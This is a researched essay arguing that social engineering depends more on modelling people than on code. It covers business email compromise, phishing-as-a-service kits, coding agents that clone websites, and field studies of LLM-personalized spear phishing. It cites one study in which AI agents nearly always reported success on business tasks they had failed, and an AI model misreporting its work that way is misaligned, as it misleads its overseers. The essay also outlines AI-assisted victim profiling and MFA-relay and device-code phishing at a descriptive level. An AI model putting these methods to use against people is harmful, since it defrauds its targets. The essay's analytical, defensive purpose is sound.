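# Social engineering: digital action whose difficulty lies in modeling people rather than writing code

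## What social engineering is, and the claim that people are the hard part

Social engineering is the practice of getting a person to hand over money, access or information by deceiving or manipulating them. A social engineer finds someone who is already authorized to grant what they want and gives that person a reason to do it, rather than looking for a fault in software as a hacker would. The practice is older than computers, but most of it now happens by email, text message, phone and video call. Criminals use it both to steal money directly and to get initial access to an organization's network.

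Official definitions of social engineering differ in scope. The computer-security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a narrow sense, tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, and a wider one that includes unauthorized access and fraud. The wider sense is more useful because in some of the costliest cases the victim pays the attacker without revealing anything secret.

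Phishing, the most familiar form, uses a deceptive message to get the recipient to click, log in, pay or reveal something. Generic phishing sends everyone the same text, while spear phishing is written for one particular recipient. NIST's definition of spear phishing, as reported by IEEE, is looser and covers any highly targeted attack. Both kinds of phishing need a pretext, which *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) defines as the scenario, role or request that makes the message look legitimate. When the pretext is most of the attack, security people call it pretexting. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* describes this as building a trusted relationship through invented scenarios, often by voice.

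Voice phishing, or vishing, is phishing by telephone or voice message. In the simulated attacks that Verizon collected, the median success rate by voice, text and other mobile channels was 40% higher than by email. Deepfakes, which are synthetic audio or video of a real person, let attackers imitate a person's face as well as their voice, as in the fraud on the engineering firm Arup.

Business email compromise is a form of social engineering that targets people who make payments as part of their job. *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a public notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes how criminals usually carry out the scam through an email account they have taken over. Criminals also imitate accounts without breaking into them. IC3 put reported losses from the scam at $3 billion in 2025, about a seventh of the $20.877 billion that victims reported for all internet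 crime. Reported losses from ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them, were $32.3 million that year, according to FBI figures cited by CyberScoop. Both numbers depend on what victims choose to report.

In an invented example of such a fraud, a thief reads on a builder's website that the firm is putting up a warehouse for a food distributor. The thief finds the project manager's name in a trade newsletter and the name of the distributor's accounts clerk on a networking site. The thief then registers an email address one letter different from the builder's and writes to the clerk as the project manager, giving new bank details for the next invoice. When the clerk asks why the account has changed, the thief gives a dull, plausible reason, mentions how far along the roof is, and adds that a late payment would hold up the crew. The clerk updates the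 record, and on Friday the distributor sends $86,000 to the new account in its ordinary payment run. The real builder calls about an overdue invoice three weeks later.

The details are typical. IC3's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* lists trusted vendors among the people criminals impersonate, and describes the pressure to act quickly or secretly. IC3 tells businesses to confirm any change of account details through a second channel, and in this case a call to the builder's number already on file would have stopped the fraud.

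### The argument that all digital action is code

Very little of that story is programming. This doesn't fit well with the idea, increasingly common among people who build AI agents, that programming is enough for anything one can do on a computer. AI agents are systems that take a series of actions with tools such as a browser, a terminal or email.

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) proposed that language models act by writing short Python programs instead of choosing from a fixed list of tools. One program can loop over many inputs, where the older format needed a separate action for each, and a model can repair a faulty program from its error messages. *CoAct-1* (2025) used code for only some of the work. Its coordinating model gave each piece of a task either to an agent that wrote code or to one that clicked through windows as a person would. A survey, *From Code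 Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), called code a "universal medium" for agents that reason and act across many environments.

Practitioners came to much the same view by using these tools. Willison (2025), in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*, argued that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code is misnamed because it is a general agent, able to automate anything a person can do by typing commands. Anthropic's Barry Zhang, whom Willison (2025) quoted the same day, said that a command shell and a file system "were all we needed". Dean Ball was slightly more careful in Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents* and wrote that the command line reaches much of what a computer can do, but "not all of it".

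*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers much of that remainder. In this system, the model acts only through terminal commands, including commands that move and click the mouse when a program offers no other way in. On 200 long browsing tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 77.5% of the time with commands and 33.5% of the time with screenshots and clicks. On a set of desktop tasks, GPT-5.5 fully completed 25.7% with commands and 13.9% with screenshots, and the command-based approach cost less per task. Most of the desktop tasks were still not fully completed, but the argument is about what code can reach, and reliability has been rising quickly.

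At its strongest, then, the argument goes like this:

1. Whatever a person does at a computer reaches the machine as input (keystrokes, clicks, files, network requests), and a program can produce the same input.
2. An agent that programs well can write that program.
3. So an agent that programs well can perform every digital act.

This looks right as a claim about inputs. A login, a payment instruction, an internet phone call and a synthetic face on a video call all leave the sender's machine as data output by a program. None of these works is about fraud or concludes that a good programmer makes a good fraudster. But that conclusion follows if "every digital act" covers everything people bring about using computers.

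### Performing an act and achieving its effect

The three steps above establish that code can do all the sending and clicking, but they don't address whether it can defraud anyone. A few lines of code can send an email, but getting $86,000 by email also requires a clerk to decide to pay. Sending, clicking and uploading are complete once a machine has accepted the input, while persuading, defrauding and recruiting are complete only when somebody else has done something.

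The psychology of influence also suggests that people are the hard part. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, defines persuasion as influence that works through the target's own thinking or decision-making and that the target can in principle resist. It classifies deception as a covert form of persuasion that works by inducing false beliefs. If social engineering consists of persuasion in this sense, every attack depends on a process in the target's mind that the attacker does not control and cannot inspect.

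Code can run without achieving the intended result even when there is nobody to persuade. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a command shell and a fictional company's business software, and asked them to fill orders, buy parts and schedule leave under written policies. Claude scored above 80% on easy tasks. On harder ones, the programs still ran but the business results were wrong. One agent, told to buy only from American vendors, ignored the country field and chose vendors whose names contained words like "American" or "Northern". The agents nearly always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the failures to uneven feedback, since a malformed command raises an error immediately but a policy breach does not.

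Newer models will make fewer such mistakes, but the imbalance comes from the situation and gets worse when the outcome is a human decision. Ivanov and colleagues could compare the company's database with the correct answer afterwards, but a thief whose email goes unanswered doesn't know whether the clerk was suspicious, was on holiday, or never saw it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), which otherwise strongly favors code as the medium of action, makes the related concession that code connects a model to the parts of an agent that perceive and plan but is "an interface to these components, not a replacement for them".

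A defender of the argument could reply that the language model that writes the program also writes the email, answers the clerk's question and knows a good deal about builders and invoices. This is fair, and it means that a system that codes well may also deceive well. But coding and deceiving are still different abilities, and whether they arrive together has to be tested by experiment. In *Don't Build Agents, Build Skills Instead*, a talk by two Anthropic staff, Zhang and Murag (2025) come close to granting this for ordinary work. They treat code as a universal interface but say that agents still lack expertise, since mathematical brilliance does not amount to knowing how to do someone's taxes. Their remedy is to write the expertise down in a folder for the agent to read. It is much less clear whether a folder of facts about an accounts clerk would enable an agent to deceive that clerk.

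The other reply, that attackers can bypass people altogether, is well supported. An attacker who exploits a software vulnerability doesn't need to persuade anyone. Verizon found that such exploits were the way in for 31% of breaches, compared with 16% for phishing and 6% for pretexting. A "human element" was present in 62%, but that is a much broader category. The claim that people are the hard part therefore applies to social engineering but not to computer crime in general, where better code can be decisive.

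### Two versions of the claim

"People are the hard part" can mean two things, and the evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for the other.

The weak version of the claim is that once a social engineer has ordinary, working software, improving it adds little to the chance that a given target complies.

The strong version is that the bottleneck is an accurate model of the particular person: what this clerk knows about the warehouse, which requests seem routine to her, what would make her pick up the phone. (Psychologists call the skill of working this out and choosing one's words accordingly planning theory of mind.)

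The strong version implies the weak one, but the weak one could be true on its own. A competent generic message might do nearly as well as a tailored one. Success might depend instead on a convincing voice, patience over a long exchange, or the number of people approached. Jones and Bergen list theory of mind as one of more than ten mechanisms that might make language models persuasive, alongside low cost per message, breadth of knowledge and fast feedback from earlier attempts. Or perhaps the outcome depends mostly on the employer's payment procedures, in which case even a perfect model of the clerk would be of little use, because the clerk isn't free to make the payment.

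### Varying one part at a time

Researchers can separate these possibilities by holding one part of the attack fixed, improving another, and measuring how much success changes. Engineers do the same with software. When Lu and colleagues removed only their agent's file system, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on the desktop tasks fell from 67.9% to 55.5%, which gives an idea of how much the file system helped.

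For a fraudulent message it helps to write success as a chain of steps, each with its own probability. The upright bar means "given that":

P(success) = P(delivered) × P(opened | delivered) × P(believed | opened) × P(acted on | believed) × P(not stopped by a check | acted on)

As an invented example, suppose the five probabilities are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.016, so 16 messages in 1,000 end in a payment the thief keeps. We can then set each probability to 1 in turn, leaving the others unchanged.

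| Step | Invented probability | Success if this step alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 0.8 | 2.0% |
| Opened | 0.5 | 3.2% |
| Believed | 0.2 | 8.0% |
| Acted on | 0.5 | 3.2% |
| Not stopped by a check | 0.4 | 4.0% |

Delivery is the step that depends most on software, and perfecting it raises the success rate by only a quarter, from 1.6% to 2.0%. In general, perfecting a step that already works with probability p multiplies the success rate by 1/p. If real attacks looked like this, the weak version of the claim would hold. The strong version would also require that knowledge of the individual is what makes the target more likely to believe and act, and that no easier method works as well.

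The last step can outweigh the others. Suppose better research triples the chance that the target believes the message, from 0.2 to 0.6, but the company starts calling suppliers back, which cuts the chance of escaping a check from 0.4 to 0.05. The overall chance of success then falls from 1.6% to 0.6%.

The formula is exact if each probability is conditional on all the steps before it, but changing one step can change the others. A better pretext might also talk the clerk out of making the call, or it might win over only the more careful readers, who then make the call. An experiment therefore has to follow each attempt to the end, because a higher click rate alone is weak evidence that more attempts succeed. People also sometimes pay out of habit or fear of a superior, without believing anything in particular, and for them "believed" has to mean something like "did not object".

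A more serious problem for the weak version is that the formula describes a single attempt. At 1.6% each, a hundred independent attempts on different companies have about an 80% chance of producing at least one payment. Software that multiplies attempts can therefore make a thief rich without making any one message more convincing. Before AI, it was already cheap to send a hundred emails but expensive to research a hundred clerks, so a fair test has to measure the number of attempts and their cost as well as the success rate.

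Clean tests are rare. Francia and colleagues came fairly close to one by having GPT-4o write phishing emails for 180 working Americans at four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. The odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each added level, roughly doubling over the three steps. But the model could also change the sender, tone and persuasive strategy between emails, so detail was not the only thing that varied. The participants also knew that the emails were simulated phishing, and they reported what they would do.

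## What an attack needs in software

The weak version of the claim assumes that the social engineer has ordinary, working software. That software has four main parts: a domain and sender's address that look right, a way to send mail that gets through the recipient's filters, a convincing website, and somewhere to receive the stolen passwords or money. The website takes more work in investment fraud because it has to show the victim an account with a rising balance.

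Some attacks need less software. On June 1, 2026, according to Microsoft's quarterly review (2026), one attacker reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organizations in under three hours. In one message the attacker asked for a list of customers' unpaid bills, and in the other asked the payroll office to redirect an executive's salary. Neither message contained a link or an attachment. The attacker needed a script, a commercial mail service and a few mailboxes to receive the replies.

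### Most of it is for sale

Criminals can rent most of what a more elaborate attack requires. Tycoon2FA, one of the largest phishing services until March 2026, cost $120 for ten days or $350 for a month, according to Microsoft (2026). The fee bought imitations of well-known login pages, ready-made attachments, help with hosting, and a screen that showed which victims had typed in their passwords. It didn't cover sending the emails. Other criminal services handled mass mailing, hosting and the resale of stolen access, according to Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026). A rival kit, Greatness, costs $289 a month, up from $120 in January 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Greatness PhaaS Adds Device Code Phishing to Bypass MFA and Steal Tokens* (2026). Microsoft (2025) concluded from a third kit, RaccoonO365, that such tools put cybercrime within reach of "virtually anyone".

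Attackers can also buy a good reputation. Help Net Security's *Microsoft disrupts phishing network behind more than a billion scam messages* (2026) describes a marketplace that sold access to Microsoft and Google business accounts, sorted by age and type of organization. The sellers got some of these accounts by posing as real organizations whose web domains had lapsed. One kit offered there had more than 2,335 templates for over 139 countries, imitating local banks, shops and government agencies in the local language.

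Fake investment sites are also cheap. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance scams, quotes a trafficking victim from a Cambodian scam compound who put the price of a copied platform at "a little over 200 USD", including the source code and versions for laptop, tablet and phone. The victim was partly repeating what a team leader had said, but the figure is in line with the price of phishing kits.

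EvilTokens, which Microsoft and the London police disrupted in September 2026, was more expensive. ITPro's *Microsoft takes down ‘EvilTokens’ hacker service* gives the price as $1,500 up front and a recurring $500, with sending tools extra. It included an AI assistant that read inboxes the customer had already broken into and suggested whom to defraud and whom to impersonate. So the most expensive of these kits sold help with deceiving people as well as code, though its way around login checks may account for some of the price.

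Attackers can buy software at a low price instead of writing it, even when it was hard to write. Somebody had to write Tycoon2FA and keep it working against constant countermeasures, but could spread the cost over thousands of customers. Software probably looks like the easy part mainly because code can be copied for almost nothing, while someone has to persuade each new victim separately.

Good kits are also harder to replace than their prices suggest. Microsoft seized Tycoon2FA's domains in March 2026 in an operation with Europol. By June, phishing messages linked to the service had fallen to 1.2 million a month, 92% below their average for the second half of 2025, and Microsoft saw no single service replace it on that scale. But Microsoft's count of all email phishing threats fell only from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June. Microsoft also attributes 62% of the phishing it blocked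 in mid-2025 to Tycoon2FA, but that figure must rest on a much narrower count, since the service sent only tens of millions of emails a month. The seizure evidently hurt Tycoon2FA's customers, but most phishing didn't depend on the service.

### Coding agents as website builders

The website is the part of a phishing attack most like ordinary programming, so it is a natural place to look for what AI coding agents add. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Bissyande (2026) asked 40 models from eight companies to copy one website from a picture of it. Each model got five differently worded prompts, for 200 attempts in all, and worked in a standard programming tool that ran its commands without human approval. The researchers wanted to know what a person with no programming skill could get, so they didn't repair code that nearly worked.

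They recorded whether each site started and displayed a page, and how closely a screenshot of it matched the original, pixel by pixel. The similarity scores are scaled so that the closest copy gets 100% and the least similar gets 0%. Of the 37 models with published results, nine produced a working site from all five prompts, and 16 didn't produce one from any of them.

| Model | Prompts that gave a working site | Relative similarity | Model time |
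|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 40% | 100% | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 96% | 7 minutes |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 100% | 92% | 11 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 100% | 54% | 13 minutes |
| Qwen Coder-Plus | 100% | 31% | 5 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 21% | 3 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 18% | 7 minutes |

GPT-5.2-Codex did best overall, producing a working site every time and a close likeness. The highest cost in the logs was $1.70, for Qwen Coder-Plus, but the logs didn't include costs for the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Models that used tools more, for example to create files and run commands, did better on both measures, while cost had almost no relation to either.

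At least two of the models failed because a safeguard made them refuse, not because they lacked the skill. Malloy and Bissyande first write that no model refused, but later name two that did, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium-3. The logs fit the later statement, since Opus 4.5 used only about 520 tokens (fragments of words), while the other Claude models used hundreds of thousands or more.

The researchers didn't try to deceive anyone with these sites, and pixel similarity is a poor guide to whether an employee would type a password into the page. The sites ran only on the researchers' own machine, so they didn't test hosting or whether the sites would survive security scanners. The study is still good evidence that copying a page no longer takes a programmer, and coding models have improved a great deal since.

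The benefit to criminals is less obvious, because they could already rent the pages they use most. Microsoft accounted for 33% of the brand impersonation attempts that the security firm Check Point tracked in the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals favor Microsoft over Apple and Google in brand phishing attacks* (2026), and every large kit includes a Microsoft login page. The gain should be greatest for pages that no kit includes, such as the staff portal of a mid-sized food distributor. Malloy and Bissyande argue that the cost of building and hosting copies of such pages has kept this kind of spear phishing rare. Agents also help the people who write the kits. TechRadar's *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts* reports that Microsoft found signs that AI had written large parts of EvilTokens.

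### Where software decides the outcome

Mail systems can stop an attack before it reaches a person, mainly through two checks. Sender authentication tests whether a message comes from the domain it claims. The domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail (a standard called SPF) and signs outgoing messages with a cryptographic key (DKIM). Filters then check the message's content, its links and the sender's record.

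Authentication, where the recipient's system enforces it, stops a thief from using the builder's exact address. The thief can still register a domain that differs by one letter and authenticate mail from it. The June campaign against payroll offices passed both checks because its mail came from a properly configured domain, though one unrelated to the executives named in the mail. A sender's record is harder to fake, which probably explains the market in aged business accounts.

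It is hard to know how much phishing gets past filters. Microsoft can count the phishing it detects but not what it misses, and researchers who send test phishing often arrange for the filters to let it in. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes a field experiment with 7,700 university staff in which the emails were exempted this way. It also reports that the university's filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails, which is difficult to interpret given the exemption. In the chain of probabilities, such an experiment sets P(delivered) close to 1. That matters little if the true figure for a criminal's mail is 0.8, but if it is 0.01, delivery is the bottleneck, and perfecting it would multiply the success rate by 100.

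Companies added a second login step, such as a texted code, so that a stolen password would be useless on its own. Tycoon2FA got around this by relaying the login through a fake page. As the victim typed the password and code, the page passed them to the real site, which accepted them. The attacker kept the session token, the piece of data that keeps a browser logged in. According to Microsoft, this worked against texted codes, one-time passcodes and approval prompts on a phone.

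Stealing a login through a lookalike site doesn't work against passkeys and hardware security keys, which Microsoft recommends for this reason. The user's device holds a secret key tied to the real site's address and proves its identity by signing a fresh challenge from that site. At a lookalike address, the device finds no matching key, so the fake site receives nothing it can reuse. The theft fails even if the victim believes the phishing email, so better persuasion helps the attacker only if it gets the victim to do something else.

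Attackers have responded with device-code phishing, the method behind EvilTokens, in which the victim enters a code on Microsoft's genuine login page that authorizes the attacker's access. Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Dismantles EvilTokens, an AI-Powered Phishing Service Tied to 12,000 Compromised Inboxes* describes the sequence. Because the login page is real, checking its address doesn't protect the victim. An administrator can disable this kind of login; otherwise, the defense depends on the victim noticing that the request is odd.

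Another approach is to get the victim to run the attacker's program. In one common form, called ClickFix, a web page tells visitors that something needs fixing or installing and gives them a command to paste into their computer. Microsoft's 2025 figures, as reported by SC Media, show that attackers got in through ClickFix in 47% of attacks and through phishing in 35%. Help Net Security describes several ClickFix sites from the fall of 2026. One imitated the download page of Google's programming tool Antigravity, and another posed as an Apple support article about speeding up a Mac. A related fake Docusign page offered an "update" that was really a commercial remote-access product.

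To run code on those machines without asking the user, an attacker would need a flaw in the software. Persuading the user to run the code avoids the difficult programming needed to exploit one. But these pages use no information about the individual visitor. They rely on habits shared by a whole group, since developers often paste installation commands. That fits the weak version of the claim and counts somewhat against the strong one.

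### Getting in through flaws or through people

In Verizon's 2026 figures, 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of vulnerabilities and 22% with phishing or pretexting. Another 13% began with the abuse of credentials such as stolen passwords. Attackers get some of those passwords by deceiving people, so the share of breaches that began with deception is more than 22% and could in principle be as high as 35%.

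The trend is toward vulnerabilities. The 2024 figures below are from the Cloud Security Alliance, and the 2025 figure for vulnerabilities is from TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

| Verizon report | Began with a vulnerability | Involved a human element |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14% | 68% |
| 2025 | 20% | 60% |
| 2026 | 31% | 62% |

Phishing stayed at 16% between the last two reports. Credential abuse is no longer in first place, but part of its decline comes from a change in Verizon's method, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). AI doesn't explain the rise in vulnerabilities, because the data end in the fall of 2025, before AI-assisted bug hunting took off. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the rise to slow repairs. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as exploited by attackers,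 down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

These percentages also leave out a good deal of social engineering. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data reached someone unauthorized. A clerk who is tricked into sending $86,000 to the wrong account has disclosed no data, so such a fraud may not appear in the figures.

More recent data are mixed. Among the intrusions that Microsoft's incident responders investigated, phishing rose from 7% to 23% in the year to June 2026 and attacks on public-facing applications rose from 15% to 24%, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). Social engineering, apparently not counting phishing, fell from 15% to 7%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*. At Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, phishing was again the most common way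 in during early 2026, accounting for over a third of the cases where investigators could tell how the attacker got in. All such shares depend heavily on which cases a company sees. Microsoft's own figures for phishing in 2025 were 35% in one set and 7% in the other.

AI may yet make software vulnerabilities so easy to exploit that attackers stop bothering to deceive people. Microsoft says in its 2026 report that finding and weaponizing a flaw, which once took human experts, often comes down to "simply writing a prompt". The company expects a record 72,000 catalogued flaws this year and expects known but unrepaired ones to pile up for several years. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* likens the situation to an economy where prices rise while output stands still.

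This objection is strong for break-ins to company networks, where exploits may well take a growing share over the next few years. An intruder with enough access could even change a supplier's bank details without asking the clerk. But AI has also made phishing cheaper, and in Microsoft's cases exploits and phishing rose together. A software flaw is useful only if it leads to what the attacker wants. A bank's security systems protect a retired couple's savings, but the couple can move the money with a few clicks, so an investment fraudster will usually find it easier to persuade the couple to send it than to break into the bank.

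Defenders can use the same AI tools to find flaws first, and a single patch protects everyone who installs it. No comparable fix exists for human judgment, so if software becomes safer in the long run, a larger share of the remaining attacks will have to rely on manipulating someone.

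## What knowledge of the target adds

The thief in the warehouse example used only a few facts, all from public web pages. Language models can now compile a target profile, a summary of the public facts about an intended victim, for thousands of people in about two days, so criminals no longer need to save this research for the most valuable victims. These profiles raise the success rate, but by less than the headlines suggest, and past a fairly low point, more information about someone doesn't seem to help. Under the strong version of the claim, in which the bottleneck is knowledge of the particular person, the increase should be large.

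### From an email address to a message

The best evidence comes from the field experiment mentioned above in connection with mail filters. Czybik and colleagues ran it at TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of the staff's regular phishing training. Given only an email address, their system searched the web for it and saved the text of the first five results. A language model extracted the information about the address's owner, and another condensed it into a profile with the person's name, institution and interests. The system then chose the most suitable of several invented senders, such as a conference organizer, and wrote a short email in that sender's name. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four as inappropriate.

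All of this took about 45 seconds and cost about three cents per person. The researchers used small models that they could run on their own hardware, far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The method works only on people with public information online, which the researchers found for 4,010 of the university's 7,741 employees (52%).

A search for a target's online traces can turn up the wrong person. In *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis from Milan, Maroni (2026) built a similar system on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and checked each stage against people whose real names and accounts were already known. The system chose the right name 51% of the time. It found the right LinkedIn account for 57% of people but the right Facebook account for only 12%, and in a third of the Facebook searches it returned an account for someone who had listed none. The topic it chose for the email suited the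 profile in 85.5% of cases but suited the real person in only 50.5%, so most of the unsuitable topics came from profiling the wrong person.

*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports accurate profiles in 88% of cases, a much better result. Maroni argues that earlier studies gave their systems more information to start from than an email address, which may explain part of the gap.

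### How much personalization raises clicks

Czybik and colleagues compared four kinds of email: spear phishing written by AI, spear phishing written by a person, and generic phishing written by each. A senior researcher wrote the human spear phishing for 100 people, spending five minutes on each target's web pages and two on the message. The human-written generic email was a password-reset notice adapted from an earlier training campaign. The AI-written one, by GPT-4o, invited staff to take a survey on the university's internal communications. The staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming but not exactly when.

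| Kind of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Published click rate | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spear phishing | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Human spear phishing | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| AI generic | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Human generic | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The published 10.0% success rate for AI spear phishing is slightly too low because it was mistakenly calculated from emails sent, while the other three rates use emails delivered. The comparable rate is 10.4%.

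Czybik and colleagues write in their abstract that personalization "almost triples" the click rate, and they give the exact factor as 2.74. This matches the pooled click rate for all personalized emails, including the 100 that a human wrote, divided by the rate for all generic ones. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from the lead author's institute, has "three times" in its subtitle and 2.4 times in its text. Dividing 10.0% by 4.1% gives the smaller number.

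All of these ratios compare different groups of people. AI spear phishing could go only to staff with a public profile, whereas 86% of the generic emails went to staff without one. Staff with a profile were more likely to click on a generic email, at 5.9% compared with 3.6% of those without. This may be because an address with no public profile is more likely to belong to someone who seldom reads it. Emails to those addresses also failed to arrive more often, 17% of the time compared with 9%.

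The researchers anticipated this problem and sent generic email instead of spear phishing to 600 people with public information, 200 from each of three profile lengths. Of the 547 whose email arrived, 32 clicked, which gives the 5.9% rate. The 10.4% rate for AI spear phishing is about 1.8 times the generic rate, though with only 32 clicks in the comparison group, the true factor could plausibly be from 1.2 to 2.5. The AI spear phishing rate was 2.1 times the rate for human-written generic email and 1.5 times the rate for AI-written generic email, and the ​difference from the AI-written email is small enough to be chance.

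AI personalization came closer to doubling the click rate than to tripling it. An attacker who emails the whole university gains less, because nearly half the staff would get a generic email either way. If every email were delivered, generic email to all 7,741 staff would produce about 370 clicks, and personalizing it wherever possible would produce about 550, or about 50% more.

Even a factor of 1.8 may overstate what an attacker gains from knowing about the individual, because the emails also differed in topic. The spear phishing consisted largely of conference invitations, seminar announcements and offers to collaborate, which academics often get, while the generic emails were about a password and a survey. Topic alone can matter a good deal. In two generic campaigns at the same university in 2024, 5.3% of academic staff clicked on one password message and 7.0% of other staff clicked on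 another. At a financial technology firm with 12,511 staff, Rozema (2025) found that click rates rose from 7.0% to 15.0% as the emails got harder to recognize as phishing on the NIST Phish Scale, which partly rates how well an email's story matches the recipients' work. A better comparison in Braunschweig would have been one well-chosen conference invitation, identical for everyone.

BIFOLD argues that the true effect is larger than the experiment found, because the models were simple and the staff had been trained and warned. The point about the models is reasonable. But training and warnings should reduce clicks on every kind of email, so removing them might not change the ratio. They may even have inflated the ratio, since staff who had practiced on password-reset messages were presumably best at spotting those.

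### Why the longest profiles did worst

Czybik and colleagues divided the staff who had public information available about them into three roughly equal groups by the length of the profile the model wrote about each person. The rates below are for delivered emails, and the generic column combines the human-written and AI-written versions.

| Length of profile | AI spear phishing | Generic email | Ratio |
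|---|---|---|---|
| Short (up to 476 tokens) | 12.7% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| Medium (477 to 656 tokens) | 12.1% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| Long (over 656 tokens) | 6.3% | 5.5% | 1.2 |

People with long profiles clicked on spear phishing half as often as everyone else, and hardly more often than similar people who received generic email clicked on that.

These people didn't click noticeably less on the generic emails, which suggests that they aren't simply more careful. This is weak evidence, because only ten people in that group clicked on a generic email and a modest difference would be easy to miss. They might instead be wary of conference invitations in particular. Many of them are probably senior academics, who get a steady stream of dubious invitations, and a password-reset email wouldn't reveal how they treat those.

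The researchers attributed the drop to the emails. They measured how much the models reused at each stage, starting with the step from web text to profile, where they scored similarity in word use from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). At the 60th percentile, the score was 0.4 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.2 for long ones. The models paraphrased more when given more material, which raised the risk of dropping a useful detail or making one up.

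Czybik and colleagues counted the share of each profile's words that reappeared in the email written from it. The median was 18% for short and medium profiles and 17% for long ones. They also compared the 15 most frequent words in each profile with the 15 most frequent in the email, leaving out words like "the". The two lists had at most two words in common in 70% of the emails to people with long profiles, 62% for medium profiles and 65% for short ones. The researchers conclude that rich input made the emails more abstract and therefore less convincing.

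That may be right, but these measures support it only weakly. The only large difference is in how freely the model paraphrased its sources, and it already paraphrased much more freely in medium profiles than in short ones, with no real loss of clicks. The emails themselves barely differed. Because 17% of a long profile is more words than 18% of a short one, the emails to this group may well have contained more about their recipients. Word counts also can't distinguish correct details from invented ones.

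Another possibility is that some profiles were long because they contained errors. The researchers sorted people by the length of the model's summary, which is only a rough guide to how much information about them is online. They also noticed that the model sometimes blended people with similar names. A blended summary would tend to be longer, and an email that drew on it could mention work the recipient had never done.

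The information itself doesn't seem to have been the problem. The senior researcher, who chose what to use and what to leave out, worked from the same kind of material, five web pages per person, and used the same invented senders. The emails went to 100 people picked at random from everyone with public information, and a quarter of them clicked, more than twice the models' rate of 10.4%. With one writer and 99 delivered emails, the researcher's rate is imprecise, between about 16% and 33%, but even the bottom of that range is well above the models' rate.

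### Which details people find convincing

Francia and colleagues asked 180 participants to judge eight emails each, two at each level of detail, and collected 1,436 usable ratings. Participants chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Afterwards, they explained what had made the best and worst emails convincing or unconvincing.

| Level | What the model knew | Would open the link |
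|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also job responsibilities | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also a coworker and a shared project | 43.0% |

The 28% increase in odds per level, reported earlier, averages out the differences between these steps. Only Level 4 clearly differed from Level 1, and telling the model what the person did all day had no added effect beyond giving their name and title.

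The gain at Level 4 also varied with how the model used what it knew. In 300 of the 358 emails at that level, a named person mentioned the participant's coworker, and participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of them. The other 58 came from a department or left the coworker out. The published percentages imply that participants said they would open the link in only 12 of those, or 21%, which is lower than the rate for emails that mentioned only the workplace. This is weak evidence, because the model chose the form itself and 58 is a small number, but it suggests that extra information in the wrong form can be less effective than very little information.

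The participants' explanations support this. Francia and colleagues counted 329 comments on personal details, two-thirds of them favorable and a third critical. The critical comments were usually about a mismatch. One person who doesn't write lesson plans got an email about them, and another read about an events coordination team that their employer doesn't have. Vague details, such as a conference with no particulars, also aroused suspicion.

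A message could also get the details right but come through a channel the recipient didn't expect. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative. One participant would have expected a shared document to be on Microsoft Teams, and another a phone call. Three-quarters of the comments on what the email asked for were also negative, and several participants took any request to verify a password as a sign that the email was fake. Francia and colleagues conclude that personalization worked "through fit, not simply through the number of details".

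A company's public web pages may give someone's title and department, but they rarely reveal whether the office shares files by email or whether suppliers normally announce new bank details in writing. An attacker can guess these habits from what is usual in the industry, but one who has read the company's mail doesn't have to, which is presumably why criminals value inboxes they have already broken into.

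More detail also changed what people would do instead of clicking. Among those responses, reporting the email fell from 37% at Level 1 to 28% at Level 4, while merely deleting it rose from 14% to 20%. This matters to an employer because reporting an email, unlike deleting it, can protect colleagues.

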